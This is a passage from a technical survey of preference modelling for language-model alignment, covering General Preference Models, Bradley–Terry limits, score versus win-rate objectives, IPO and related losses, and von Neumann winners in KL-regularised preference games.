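For responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the formula preserves the ranking, but the preference strengths don't add up as they would under Bradley–Terry. The response with reward 1 beats the one with reward 0 by 0.71, and the response with reward 2 beats the one with reward 1 by 0.32. Under Bradley–Terry, the top response should beat the bottom one by the sum, 1.02, but the formula gives 0.89.

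A model with one plane can still come close to Bradley–Terry by placing all responses in a narrow arc and using a large weight, because the sine of a small angle nearly equals the angle. With two planes, it can match Bradley–Terry exactly if the rewards are bounded. It keeps a scaled-down [r, 1] in the first plane and makes up the missing length along one fixed direction in the second. Vectors that point in the same direction score 0 against each other, so the added length doesn't affect the comparison.

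The second plane also makes it possible to fit preferences that defeat Bradley–Terry without containing a cycle. In the earlier example, where Bradley–Terry wrongly ranks B above A, the scores are 0.20 for A over B, 0.20 for A over C and 2.94 for B over C. A GPM with λ₁ = 2.94 matches all three scores with these vectors of length 1:

| Response | First plane | Second plane |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.068, −0.068) | (0.995, 0) |
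| B | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

B and C are a quarter-turn apart, which gives B the largest possible lead over C. A lies almost entirely in the second plane, where B and C have no component, so A nearly ties with both. Unit vectors in a single plane could not produce these scores. If A led both B and C by 0.20 in a single plane, B could lead C by at most 0.40, which is a 60% preference instead of 95%.

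### How many planes are enough?

The scores for n responses form an n × n table in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Zhang and colleagues prove that GPM can reproduce any such table if it has enough planes. Their construction gives each response its own plane. Response i has a = 1 in plane i and a = 0 in every other plane. Its b in plane l is half the score of response l against it. When i is compared with j, planes i and j each contribute half of s(i≻j), and the other planes contribute nothing.

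This works like a lookup table and uses 2n numbers per response. A second theorem shows that n numbers per response are enough when n is even, because a change of coordinates turns any skew-symmetric table into blocks like those of R, each multiplied by a weight. For 8 responses, that means 8 numbers per response, or four planes.

But a trained GPM has the same number of planes for every prompt, no matter how many responses there are. Its table of scores is a product of matrices whose inner dimension is 2k, so the table's rank (the number of independent rows) is at most 2k. Real preferences may have a higher rank. For example, 100 responses have 4,950 separate scores, but if each response has a vector of six numbers, the model has only 600 numbers to fit them. The theorems also don't establish that a network can learn suitable vectors from data, or that those vectors will predict preferences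 between new responses.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that with only one plane, no response can beat every member of a cycle. The members would all have to lie in the half-circle anticlockwise of the winner, and responses within a half-circle cannot form a cycle. Two planes are enough, because one can represent the cycle and the other the winner's lead.

Huang and colleagues also claim that for any fixed k, some cycle rules out such a winner. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it assumes that each member of the cycle has the same coordinates in every plane and shows only that no further vector then beats them all. A GPM with at least two planes could represent the same cycle with different vectors, using the two-plane arrangement that the paper constructs. Training might still settle on an arrangement that rules out a winner, and experiments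 would be needed to show whether it does.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The mathematics is much older than language models. In expected-utility theory, an option has a utility u, and a person prefers lottery p to lottery q if p has the higher expected utility. In the 1980s, Peter Fishburn replaced the difference in utility with a more general function φ(p, q), which is linear in each lottery and changes sign when they swap places. With a finite set of outcomes it takes the form

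φ(p, q) = Σ p_i q_j φ(i, j),

summed over all i and j. Choosing φ(i, j) = u(i) − u(j) brings back expected utility, and other choices allow cycles. This is skew-symmetric bilinear utility, and Umer and colleagues describe GPM as a version of it with learned vectors.

Work on evaluating game players is closer to GPM. The Elo system gives each chess player one rating and predicts results from the difference, much as Bradley–Terry does. It fails for players who beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In "Re-evaluating Evaluation" (2018), David Balduzzi and colleagues kept the rating but added a vector for each player, and compared the vectors with the same kind of block operator that GPM uses. In 2019 they studied the one-plane case as the "disk game". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the 2018 paper already proved results similar to their expressiveness theorem. Their contribution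 is to have a language model compute the vectors from text, so GPM can score responses that nobody has compared before.

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a similar method from statistics, dating from 2010, that learns skew-symmetric functions without assuming transitivity. It also raises the question of why anyone would assume transitivity without knowing that it holds. One reason is that the assumption saves data. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons in which A beats B and B beats C can predict by how much A beats C. A general model has to learn this from comparisons of A with C, or of similar responses.

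### Separating ranking from cycles

Huang and colleagues try to keep this advantage by combining the two models. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds a reward difference to a GPM score:

s(y≻y') = r(y) − r(y') + (GPM score of y over y').

Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in 2018, has the same form. HRC is also a restricted GPM in which one plane holds [r, 1] and is not rescaled to length 1.

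The justification is a theorem, again from work on games, that any table of scores splits into a ranking part and a cyclic part. Let f(y) be the average score of y against a given pool of responses. The ranking part of s(y≻y') is f(y) − f(y'), and the remainder is the cyclic part, which averages zero for each response. For the example with 55%, 55% and 95%, the split looks like this:

| Pair | Score | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
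|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | −0.78 | 0.98 |
| B over C | 2.94 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| C over A | −0.20 | −1.18 | 0.98 |

The cyclic part is a perfectly even cycle, even though the preferences contain no cycle. A large cyclic part therefore shows only that the preferences depart from Bradley–Terry. The ranking part puts B ahead of A, the same mistake Bradley–Terry makes, and adding the cyclic part corrects it. Since f is an average over a pool, the split between the ranking and cyclic parts also changes with the pool.

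A trained HRC doesn't cleanly separate the ranking from the cyclic part. The vectors contribute nothing to the ranking only if they average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the supposedly cyclic part may carry some of the ranking.

### Tests on artificial cycles

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether GPM could learn cycles. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They arranged the labels into cycles by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. For example, suppose C is more honest than A, and A is more honest than B, but B is more helpful than C. If the first two pairs are judged on honesty and the third on helpfulness, C beats A, A beats B and B beats C. They built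 four datasets of 216 to 363 instances and trained a model with 2 billion parameters (2B) on each for 50 passes.

GPM predicted 100% of the test labels correctly on all four datasets, while Bradley–Terry scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. No reward can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so Bradley–Terry could score at most 66.7%. It came within about five points of that limit on three of the datasets. The paper's abstract likens Bradley–Terry to random guessing, which fits only the 50.0% result.

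The perfect score shows that GPM can represent cycles in practice as well as in theory. It is weak evidence of how GPM would perform on new data, because the test reused the training dataset with different pairs. The model may already have seen the same responses in other comparisons. No judge expressed these cyclic preferences, since the cycles came from switching criteria.

Huang and colleagues made the task harder by adding a fourth response that beats the three in the cycle. Half of the six pairs then involve the clear winner. The models first went from 50% to about 75% accuracy, the score expected from recognising the winner and guessing the other pairs. They then learned the cycle, except for the GPM with one plane, which never did, as expected from its geometry. HRC identified the winner sooner than a GPM with two planes and ended with higher accuracy.

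### Tests on ordinary preferences

RewardBench is a more realistic test, in which a model has to pick the better of two responses to prompts covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry and GPM versions of two language models, Gemma-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on about 80,000 preference pairs. Huang and colleagues later retrained both kinds of model from scratch, using the same two language models, a similar dataset and code based on GPM's official release. They report results on *RewardBench 2* (2025), which has previously unused human prompts and typically requires a model to pick the best of four responses.

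| Model | RewardBench, 2B | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench 2, 2B | RewardBench 2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 74.85 | 90.56 | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| GPM, one plane | 80.33 | 91.37 | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| GPM, two planes | 80.43 | 91.60 | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| GPM, best of one to four planes | 82.29 | 91.90 | not tested | not tested |
| HRC, reward plus one plane | not tested | not tested | 57.63 | 70.95 |

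On the original benchmark, GPM's best 2B version beat Bradley–Terry by 7.44 points. Most of the gain came from chat, where the score rose from 67.32 to 79.61, and difficult chat, where it rose from 63.37 to 75.66. The safety score fell slightly. The 8B model gained only 1.34 points. In the paper's ablations, all 16 variants of the 2B GPM beat Bradley–Terry by more than 5 points, but 3 of the 16 variants at 8B scored below Bradley–Terry.

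The gain probably doesn't come from representing cycles. Each item compares only two responses, so a reward could in principle get every item right. The GPM with one plane achieved 5.48 of the 7.44 points, although its vectors have length 1 and so describe each response with a single number, an angle. The prompt's weight changes only how strongly that model prefers a response, not which one it prefers. Most of the improvement therefore came without extra numbers per response, perhaps because bounded scores or the temperature made training easier.

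The results on RewardBench 2 fit this suspicion. GPM's advantage nearly disappears there, with differences from Bradley–Terry between −0.61 and +0.47 points. This may be due to the change of benchmark or to a stronger baseline, since Huang and colleagues gave every model a temperature of 0.1, while Zhang and colleagues write the Bradley–Terry loss without one. Huang and colleagues' comparison is the closest thing to an independent replication of GPM as a reward model, although they were proposing a rival.

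HRC did better than both, but its lead over the best alternative was also small, at 1.23 points at 2B and 0.85 at 8B. Removing the rescaling to length 1 from a larger 8B version raised its score by 0.58 points to 71.25, above every standard version, although according to the theory this change should hurt. Huang and colleagues emphasise the part of the benchmark with several equally good answers, where the 8B HRC scored 74.51% against 73.53% for Bradley–Terry. That difference appears to be a single item, since the reported percentages all match whole numbers of items out of 102.

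## What changes when a preference score replaces the reward?

The simplest way to train a language model on preference scores is to keep the RLHF objective and put the score where the reward was. But a score compares two responses, so training also needs an opponent, a policy μ that supplies the second response. Zhang and colleagues look for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E_{y∼π, y'∼μ}[s(y≻y')] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

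averaged over prompts. The opponent is usually the reference policy. Write s(y≻μ) for the average score of y against responses drawn from μ. If μ stays fixed, the first term is the average of s(y≻μ) over the policy's responses, and the derivation of the RLHF optimum goes through with s(y≻μ) in place of r(y):

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(s(y≻μ)/β) / Z.

### The case where nothing changes

Under Bradley–Terry, s(y≻y') = r(y) − r(y'), so

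s(y≻μ) = r(y) − E_{y'∼μ}[r(y')].

The last term, the opponent's average reward, is the same for every y. Shifting all rewards by a constant doesn't change the optimal policy, so the optimum is exactly that of reward-based RLHF. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. A stronger opponent lowers every score by the same amount but doesn't change which policy is best.

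The converse holds too. Suppose that the optimum is the same for every opponent. Then the gap s(y≻μ) − s(z≻μ) must be the same whether the opponent always produces z or always produces some third response w. Against z the gap is s(y≻z), because z scores zero against itself. Against w it is s(y≻w) − s(z≻w). Setting the two equal gives

s(y≻z) = s(y≻w) − s(z≻w),

which is Bradley–Terry with s(y≻w) as the reward of y. So the score objective reproduces RLHF when Bradley–Terry holds, and when it fails, the choice of opponent affects the result.

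### Score or win rate?

Many pairwise methods maximise the win rate instead. They replace s(y≻y') in the objective with the preference probability P(y≻y'), so each response is scored by its average win rate against the opponent μ, P(y≻μ). This leads to a different policy even when Bradley–Terry holds. For example, suppose there are three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 4, the reference policy and the opponent both choose among them uniformly, and β = 1.

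| Reward | Average score | Optimal probability, score | Win rate | Optimal probability, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.67 | 1.7% | 26% | 25.6% |
| 1 | −0.67 | 4.7% | 43% | 30.1% |
| 4 | 2.33 | 93.6% | 81% | 44.3% |

Much of this difference comes from scale. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so at β = 1 they can multiply the reference policy's odds by at most e, about 2.7. Lowering β to 0.137 for the win rate alone gives probabilities of 1.7%, 5.6% and 92.7%, close to the score's result. No β makes the two agree exactly, because the gaps have different proportions. The scores rise by 1 and then by 3, while the win rates rise by 0.16 and then by 0.39. Still, an experiment that runs both objectives at the same β mostly compares a weak penalty with a strong one.

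The win rate loses information when the opponent is weak. Suppose the opponent always produces a response with reward 0, and the policy can choose between responses with rewards of 5 and 10. Their win rates are 99.3% and 99.995%. At β = 0.1, the win-rate objective raises the odds of the better response by only 7%, although 99.3% of judges would prefer it in a direct comparison. The score objective multiplies the same odds by exp(50).

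Because the score is the log-odds of winning a vote, moving from 50% to 73% of the votes adds 1 to it, and so does moving from 99% to 99.6%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this undesirable. The last fraction of a percent is worth pursuing if the log-odds measure how much better one response is. But they are computed from agreement among judges, who can all prefer one response for a minor reason, such as a typing error in the other.

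Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two objectives at least rank responses in the same order, because both s(y≻μ) and P(y≻μ) rise with r(y). Without that assumption, the rankings can differ. Suppose the opponent produces two responses equally often. One candidate wins 99% of the votes against the first and 30% against the second, while another wins 75% against each.

| Candidate | Average score | Win rate |
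|---|---|---|
| 99% and 30% | 1.87 | 64.5% |
| 75% and 75% | 1.10 | 75% |

The score is higher for the candidate with one large win and one loss, while the win rate is higher for the consistent candidate. At β = 0.1, the score objective multiplies the odds of the first candidate against the second by more than 2,000, while the win-rate objective cuts them to about a third of their original value.

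The two objectives can also rank whole policies differently, even under Bradley–Terry, as Munos and colleagues point out. Against an opponent with reward 0, a policy that always earns a reward of 1 has an average reward of 1 and a win rate of 73%. A policy that earns 6 half the time and −2 half the time has an average reward of 2 but a win rate of 56%. Always earning 6 would be better under both objectives, so the conflict matters when the policy can't do that, for example because the 6 and the −2 belong to different prompts and the network can't improve on one without getting worse on the other.

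The win rate is also more practical to train on, because a single vote, recorded as 1 or 0, is an unbiased estimate of P(y≻y') and can be used directly in a training loss. The log-odds of a single vote are plus or minus infinity, so the score objective needs a preference model to supply its scores, and it inherits that model's errors.

### When preferences are nearly certain

Both objectives belong to a family that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO. Its members maximise

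E_{y∼π, y'∼μ}[Ψ(P(y≻y'))] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the win-rate objective. If Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), it is the score objective. Zhang and colleagues contrast their objective with this earlier work, which they describe as maximising the win rate, but the score objective was already there. The earlier paper used it to explain what RLHF and DPO do under Bradley–Terry, and then argued against it. The newer element is a preference model whose scores need not be differences of rewards.

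The argument against log-odds is that they can overwhelm the KL penalty. If every judge prefers y to y', the score is infinite, and the optimal policy never produces y' however large β is. The problem grows gradually as judges approach unanimity. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and opponent, and a heavy penalty of β = 5, the optimal probabilities of the preferred response are as follows.

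| Judges who prefer it | Score objective | Win-rate objective |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 50.5% |
| 90% | 61% | 52.0% |
| 99% | 71% | 52.4% |
| 99.99% | 86% | 52.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 52.5% |

Small datasets make this worse, because they contain unanimous verdicts on pairs that the full population of judges would split on. If 80% of judges prefer y, there is about a 50% chance that three randomly chosen judges all pick it. With one label per pair, every observed preference is unanimous.

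DPO is the most exposed, since it fits the policy directly to the labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a policy over three responses on three labels: the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the first beats the third. DPO learned to always produce the first response at every β they tried. They add that DPO pushes the probability of a response to zero if it lost its only comparison, which is common when a small dataset covers a large space of possible texts. These are toy experiments run for 18,000 steps, and developers can limit the effect by stopping training early.

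RLHF with a separate reward model suffers less from the problem, though not by design. Fitting the labels exactly may require infinite rewards, but a regularised reward model produces only finite ones, and this underfitting keeps the policy near the reference policy.

GPM offers similar protection because its scores are bounded. If the bound is λ in log-odds, training can multiply the reference policy's odds between two responses by at most exp(2λ/β), so raising β always pulls the policy back toward the reference. With λ = 4.6, a unanimous pair counts as a 99% preference, and the 100% in the last row of the table becomes 71%. Zhang and colleagues use the bound in a convergence proof, but when they contrast the score with the win rate, they say the score can take arbitrary values.

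The bound only partly resolves the objection. GPM learns its weights λ from the same labels, so training on unanimous data increases them unless something else limits them. A near-certain preference also still has far more influence under a bounded score than under a win rate. The reply does show that unbounded log-odds cause the collapse to a single response, and that a score objective can avoid them.

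### Fitting win rates without a reward model

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prefer the win-rate objective, and they derive a training loss for it called Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Like DPO, it works on a fixed set of labelled pairs. The derivation starts from the optimum, where

h(y, y') = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y')/π_ref(y'))

must equal (P(y≻μ) − P(y'≻μ))/β for every pair. One could fit this by least squares if the win rates were known. IPO replaces the gap between the two win rates with the single recorded vote on y against y', which is 1 or 0.

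This works, even though a vote between y and y' contains no information about how either does against other responses, because h is a difference between one number for y and one for y'. Each response appears in many pairs, so fitting its number to all of its votes averages over its opponents. If both members of every pair are drawn independently from μ, the two squared losses differ only by a constant.

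Each record enters the loss twice, once as a win with target 1/β and once, with the responses swapped, as a loss with target 0. Combining the two leaves

L(π) = E[(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))²].

DPO's loss always falls as h grows, but IPO's loss rises again once h passes 1/(2β), so IPO has a finite target for h even when the preference is unanimous. With two responses and a uniform reference policy, that target gives the preferred response a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1.

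The proof that the IPO loss has a unique minimum at the right policy assumes that μ can produce every response that the reference policy can, but a preference dataset contains only a tiny fraction of those responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a counterexample with three responses, of which the data compare only two. The loss fixes the ratio between those two probabilities but not how much probability goes to the third, so the KL divergence from the reference policy can be unbounded. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues more generally that IPO controls ratios between responses but not the policy's distance from the reference. IPO therefore fixes one way the penalty can fail, but not this one. Methods that sample from the policy during training can measure the divergence on the policy's own responses, including those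 missing from the dataset.

### A family of losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, place DPO and IPO in a wider family. (Its abbreviation is also GPO, but it is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Optimization.) Every member minimises

E[f(β·h(y_w, y_l))]

over a fixed dataset, for some convex function f that decreases at zero. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss (z − 1)² gives IPO, and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) gives an earlier method called SLiC. Other losses from the literature on classification, such as the exponential loss, give methods that nobody had tried.

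Tang and colleagues' losses differ from ΨPO, although Raheja and Pochhi present them under that name. The function Ψ in ΨPO changes the objective the policy is trained to maximise, while f in Tang and colleagues' losses determines how the policy fits the labels.

Tang and colleagues prove that minimising any of these losses gives the same policy as fitting a reward by minimising f(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) and then running RLHF on that reward. For the squared loss, they show that the fitted reward is the average win rate against μ plus a constant, without assuming anything about the preferences. Using a target of 1 instead of IPO's 1/2 doubles the reward, which has the same effect as halving β. For the logistic loss, the fitted reward has a known formula only under Bradley–Terry.

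The choice of f seems to matter less in practice than these differences suggest. Tang and colleagues varied β and the length of training in a controlled experiment, and found that performance first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. This trade-off was similar across the losses, though the best β could differ greatly between them. The losses also performed similarly on a summarisation task once β was tuned for each.

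### Still one number per response

All these objectives share a limitation. Let u(y, y') be any pairwise signal at all, such as a score, a probability or the output of a model that reads both responses together. Against a fixed opponent, the policy's payoff is

E_{y∼π}[R(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), where R(y) = E_{y'∼μ}[u(y, y')].

This is the RLHF objective with R as the reward. Averaging over the opponent's responses gives each y a single number, so the policy's rewards always rank the responses, even if the preferences contain cycles. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make the same point about their own objective, whose standard solution is RLHF with the win rate as the reward.

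A win rate against a fixed reference policy can be a better reward than a fitted Bradley–Terry reward, because it has a definite meaning whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that estimating this win rate requires only the preference probabilities for pairs that can occur.

A win rate also puts prompts on a common scale. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses as its reward the share of the reference model's responses that a given response beats. If ties never occur, this share is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. In the simplest version of the objective, the optimal policy then beats the reference 58% of the time at β = 1 and 90% at β = 0.1, whatever the prompt. With rewards such as the fraction of software tests passed, ties are common and these results hold only approximately.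 A drawback of the common scale is that a prompt whose responses are all nearly equal affects the policy as much as one whose responses differ greatly.

Averaging still discards information when a preference score replaces the reward. Take the earlier example in which 55% of judges prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C and 95% prefer B to C. Against a uniform opponent, the average scores are 0.13 for A, 0.91 for B and −1.05 for C, so the score objective still favours B, although most judges prefer A to B. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of B against A by more than 2,000, compared with about 80 for RLHF with the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards and 2.7 for the win-rate objective.

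The score is also more sensitive than the win rate to rare bad responses from the opponent. If A and B split the rest equally, the score favours A only when C makes up less than 7% of the opponent's responses, while the earlier threshold for the win rate was one ninth, or about 11%. In a perfectly even cycle, every response has an average score of zero against a uniform opponent, so training returns the reference policy, as RLHF does.

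The rewards can change during training only if the opponent does. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the equilibrium of the win-rate game with an equation in which the policy's logits (its log-probabilities up to a constant) equal the reference policy's logits plus a term that is linear in the opponent's policy. If the opponent is fixed, that term is a fixed list of rewards. If the opponent instead follows the policy, C in the example becomes rare as training favours B, and A is the best response to an opponent that mostly produces B.

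A summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues suggests that training against a fixed opponent can be a poor way to learn to beat it. They trained one model to beat the fixed reference model and another to beat its own current version, with the same KL penalty. PaLM 2 Large, acting as judge, preferred the first model's summaries to the reference model's 94.3% of the time, and the second model's 98.3% of the time. When the two trained models were compared directly, it preferred the second model's summaries 78.9% of the time. One possible reason is that a model with a win rate near 100% has little to gain from improving, while a model that plays itself is always evenly matched. Another is that the second model moved further from the reference. Munos and colleagues did not tune the settings for each method, and they present the results as an illustration, not as evidence that one method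 is superior.

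## What is the equilibrium of a preference game?

A model trained against a fixed opponent learns to beat that opponent, but another policy may still beat the model. One remedy is to look for a policy that is preferred to every opponent at least half the time, which turns training into a two-player game. An equilibrium policy of this game is called a von Neumann winner, and one always exists, even when preferences contain cycles.

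### The game

In the preference game, each of two players picks a policy. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and a judge compares the responses. Munos and colleagues pay the first player its win rate,

P(π≻π') = E_{y∼π, y'∼π'}[P(y≻y')],

and the second player P(π'≻π). With a tie counting as half a win for each side, the two payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same policies, and swapping their policies swaps their payoffs. If the payoffs are preference scores instead, the players receive s(π≻π') and s(π'≻π), which add up to zero.

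Suppose that the first player has to announce its policy, and the second player then picks the policy that does best against it. The first player should solve

max_π min_π' P(π≻π').

In a cycle, announcing any single response is a mistake, because another response beats it. A random policy is harder to exploit, since the opponent knows the probabilities but not which response will come up. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomising removes the disadvantage of going first altogether. His minimax theorem covers every two-player constant-sum game with finitely many options, which includes this one as long as responses have a maximum length:

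max_π min_π' P(π≻π') = min_π' max_π P(π≻π').

We call this common value v. On the left side, the first player announces its policy first and secures v. On the right side, the second player announces its policy first and, by symmetry, also secures v, which leaves 1 − v for the first player. The two sides are equal, so v = 1 − v and v = 1/2.

A policy π* that solves the max-min problem therefore wins at least half the time against any policy. If both players use π*, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for scores, where the value is zero and π* scores at least zero on average against any policy.

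Two facts make small games easy to solve. First, it is enough to check that no single response beats π*, because the win rate of π* against any policy is an average of its win rates against that policy's responses. Second, every response that π* sometimes produces must tie with π*, because none of them can beat it and their win rates against it average one half, since π* ties with itself.

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. If both players use π, the gap is the highest win rate any policy achieves against π, minus π's lowest win rate against any policy. It is zero for a von Neumann winner. If 60% of judges prefer C to A and no other response beats A more often, the policy that always produces A has a gap of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

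### Where the idea comes from

The von Neumann winner began as a voting rule that chooses the winner by lottery. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965. Peter Fishburn, whose generalisation of expected utility anticipated GPM, studied it in 1984 under the name "maximal lotteries". *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) cites both works and calls the concept by another common name, the minimax winner.

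The name "von Neumann winner" comes from *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, by Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015). In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two actions and observes only which one wins. In the contextual version, which the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes, the learner first sees some information about the situation, as a language model sees a prompt. According to *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018), the von Neumann winner was meant to overcome the limitations of the Borda winner and the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others. In a cycle of three, each option beats exactly one other, so all three tie under the Copeland rule.

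*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) extended the idea to reinforcement learning with sequences of actions. It proved that finding a von Neumann winner reduces to finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with ordinary rewards, a problem for which algorithms already existed. Munos and colleagues then applied the idea to language models under the name Nash learning from human feedback.

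Dudík and colleagues define the contextual winner as a probability distribution over policies. The minimax theorem assumes that players can mix their options freely. When the policies are neural networks, there may be no single network that reproduces a random choice between two trainable ones, so the theorem guarantees a winning mixture of networks but not a single winning network.

### When one response beats all the others

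If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner always produces it. Suppose instead that the von Neumann winner π* sometimes produced something other than the Condorcet winner c. A policy that always produces c would tie with π* whenever π* also produced c, and get more than half of the votes the rest of the time. It would therefore beat π* overall, which no policy can do.

The proof uses only c's majority against every other response, so it also applies to scores, which are positive exactly when the win rate is above one half. In the earlier example with preferences of 55%, 55% and 95%, both games select A, while the fitted Bradley–Terry reward and training against a uniform opponent both favoured B.

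Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, find exactly which payoffs have this property. They pay the first player Ψ(P(y≻y')), for an arbitrary function Ψ, and assume that no two responses tie. The first player's equilibrium policy is guaranteed to be the Condorcet winner alone, whenever there is one, if and only if

Ψ(q) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for q above 1/2, and Ψ(q) < Ψ(1/2) for q below 1/2.

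Ψ doesn't have to be increasing. Shi and colleagues see this as evidence that the approach is robust to errors in the preference model. A learned model distorts the true preference probabilities, but as long as it correctly identifies which response the majority prefers in every pair, the equilibrium is still the Condorcet winner.

That is reassuring when majorities are large, but much less so when they are small. If a preference model estimated P(A≻B) at 49% instead of 55%, B would become the model's Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium would switch from always producing A to always producing B. Judge models are also least consistent on close pairs.

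A similar result holds when no single response beats all the others. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. A Condorcet winner forms a Smith set by itself, and otherwise the set contains a cycle. The equilibrium policy π* of either game produces only members of the Smith set. If π* sometimes produced a response outside the set, a policy that draws only from the members, in the same proportions as π*, would beat it. If π* produced no members at all, any member would beat it.

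Shi and colleagues prove that this property also requires Ψ(q) + Ψ(1 − q) = 2Ψ(1/2), which keeps the game symmetric. Win rates and log-odds both satisfy this condition.

### Solving a cycle

Without a Condorcet winner, and if there are no ties, every response loses to some other, so the equilibrium has to randomise. Take the cycle

P(A≻B) = 0.9, P(B≻C) = 0.6 and P(C≻A) = 0.6.

Let a, b and c be the equilibrium probabilities of responses A, B and C. Each response must tie with the mixture, so its expected gain against one rival must equal its expected loss to the other. A's win rate is 0.4 above an even split against B and 0.1 below it against C, which gives 0.4b = 0.1c. The condition for B is 0.1c = 0.4a, and the condition for C is 0.1a = 0.1b. So a = b and c = 4a, and the probabilities are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. In any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin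 between the other two.

C is the most common response at equilibrium, even though A has the largest win and the highest Borda score (0.65, against 0.50 for C and 0.35 for B). The fitted Bradley–Terry rewards for A, C and B are 0.83, 0.42 and 0, so reward maximisation always produces A. But an opponent that always produces C beats that policy 60% of the time. Only B beats C, and B is risky to play because it loses so heavily to A, so C can be played most often.

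With score payoffs, the margins are the log-odds, 2.20 for A over B and 0.41 for each of the other pairs. The equilibrium probabilities become 0.135, 0.135 and 0.730. The two equilibria provide different guarantees, as their results against each response show.

| Opponent | Win-rate equilibrium: win rate | Win-rate equilibrium: average score | Score equilibrium: win rate | Score equilibrium: average score |
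|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | −0.10 | 51.9% | 0 |
| Always B | 50% | 0.10 | 48.1% | 0 |
| Always C | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The score equilibrium loses to B slightly more often than it wins. Its guarantee applies to the mean log-odds, where a few lopsided wins when it produces A offset many narrow losses when it produces C. Its duality gap is zero in scores but 3.8 percentage points in win rates. Zhang and colleagues state their convergence theorem for GPO in terms of scores, so the theorem does not guarantee a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons.

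The shortfall is small here but grows when one preference is nearly unanimous. If 99.99% of judges preferred A to B, the score equilibrium would produce C 92% of the time and win only 42.8% of comparisons against B. The win-rate equilibrium would produce C 71% of the time.

Strength of preference therefore has no effect on the equilibrium when there is a Condorcet winner, but it matters in a cycle. There, a preference model that gets every majority right can still produce the wrong mixture if its margins are wrong. Shi and colleagues also discuss payoffs that record only which response has the majority. If a win and a loss count equally in such a game, each response in a cycle of three gets a probability of one third, whatever the margins.

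### Adding the KL penalty

The KL penalty carries over from RLHF to the game. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, keep it for the same main reason and add that it keeps the policy random. Each player pays for its own departure from the reference policy, and the first player's net payoff is

J(π, π') = P(π≻π') − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π'‖π_ref).

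The second player's payoff is the same expression with π and π' exchanged, so the payoffs still add up to 1 and the value is still 1/2.

Against any fixed opponent, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(P(y≻π')/β) and rescales. At equilibrium, the opponent uses the same policy, so

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(P(y≻π*)/β) / Z.

This is the formula for the RLHF optimum, except that the reward of y is its win rate against π* itself. Changing the policy changes the rewards, so one generally can't compute the solution directly from the formula, and training has to approach it by repeated updates.

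Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The uniqueness argument is short. Suppose that the players' policies at equilibrium are π and π'. Each is the best response to the other, so the formula for the best policy gives

log(π(y)/π'(y)) = [P(y≻π') − P(y≻π)]/β + constant.

Now average both sides over π, average them over π', and subtract the second result from the first. The left side becomes KL(π‖π') + KL(π'‖π), and the right side becomes

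[P(π≻π') − P(π≻π) − P(π'≻π') + P(π'≻π)]/β.

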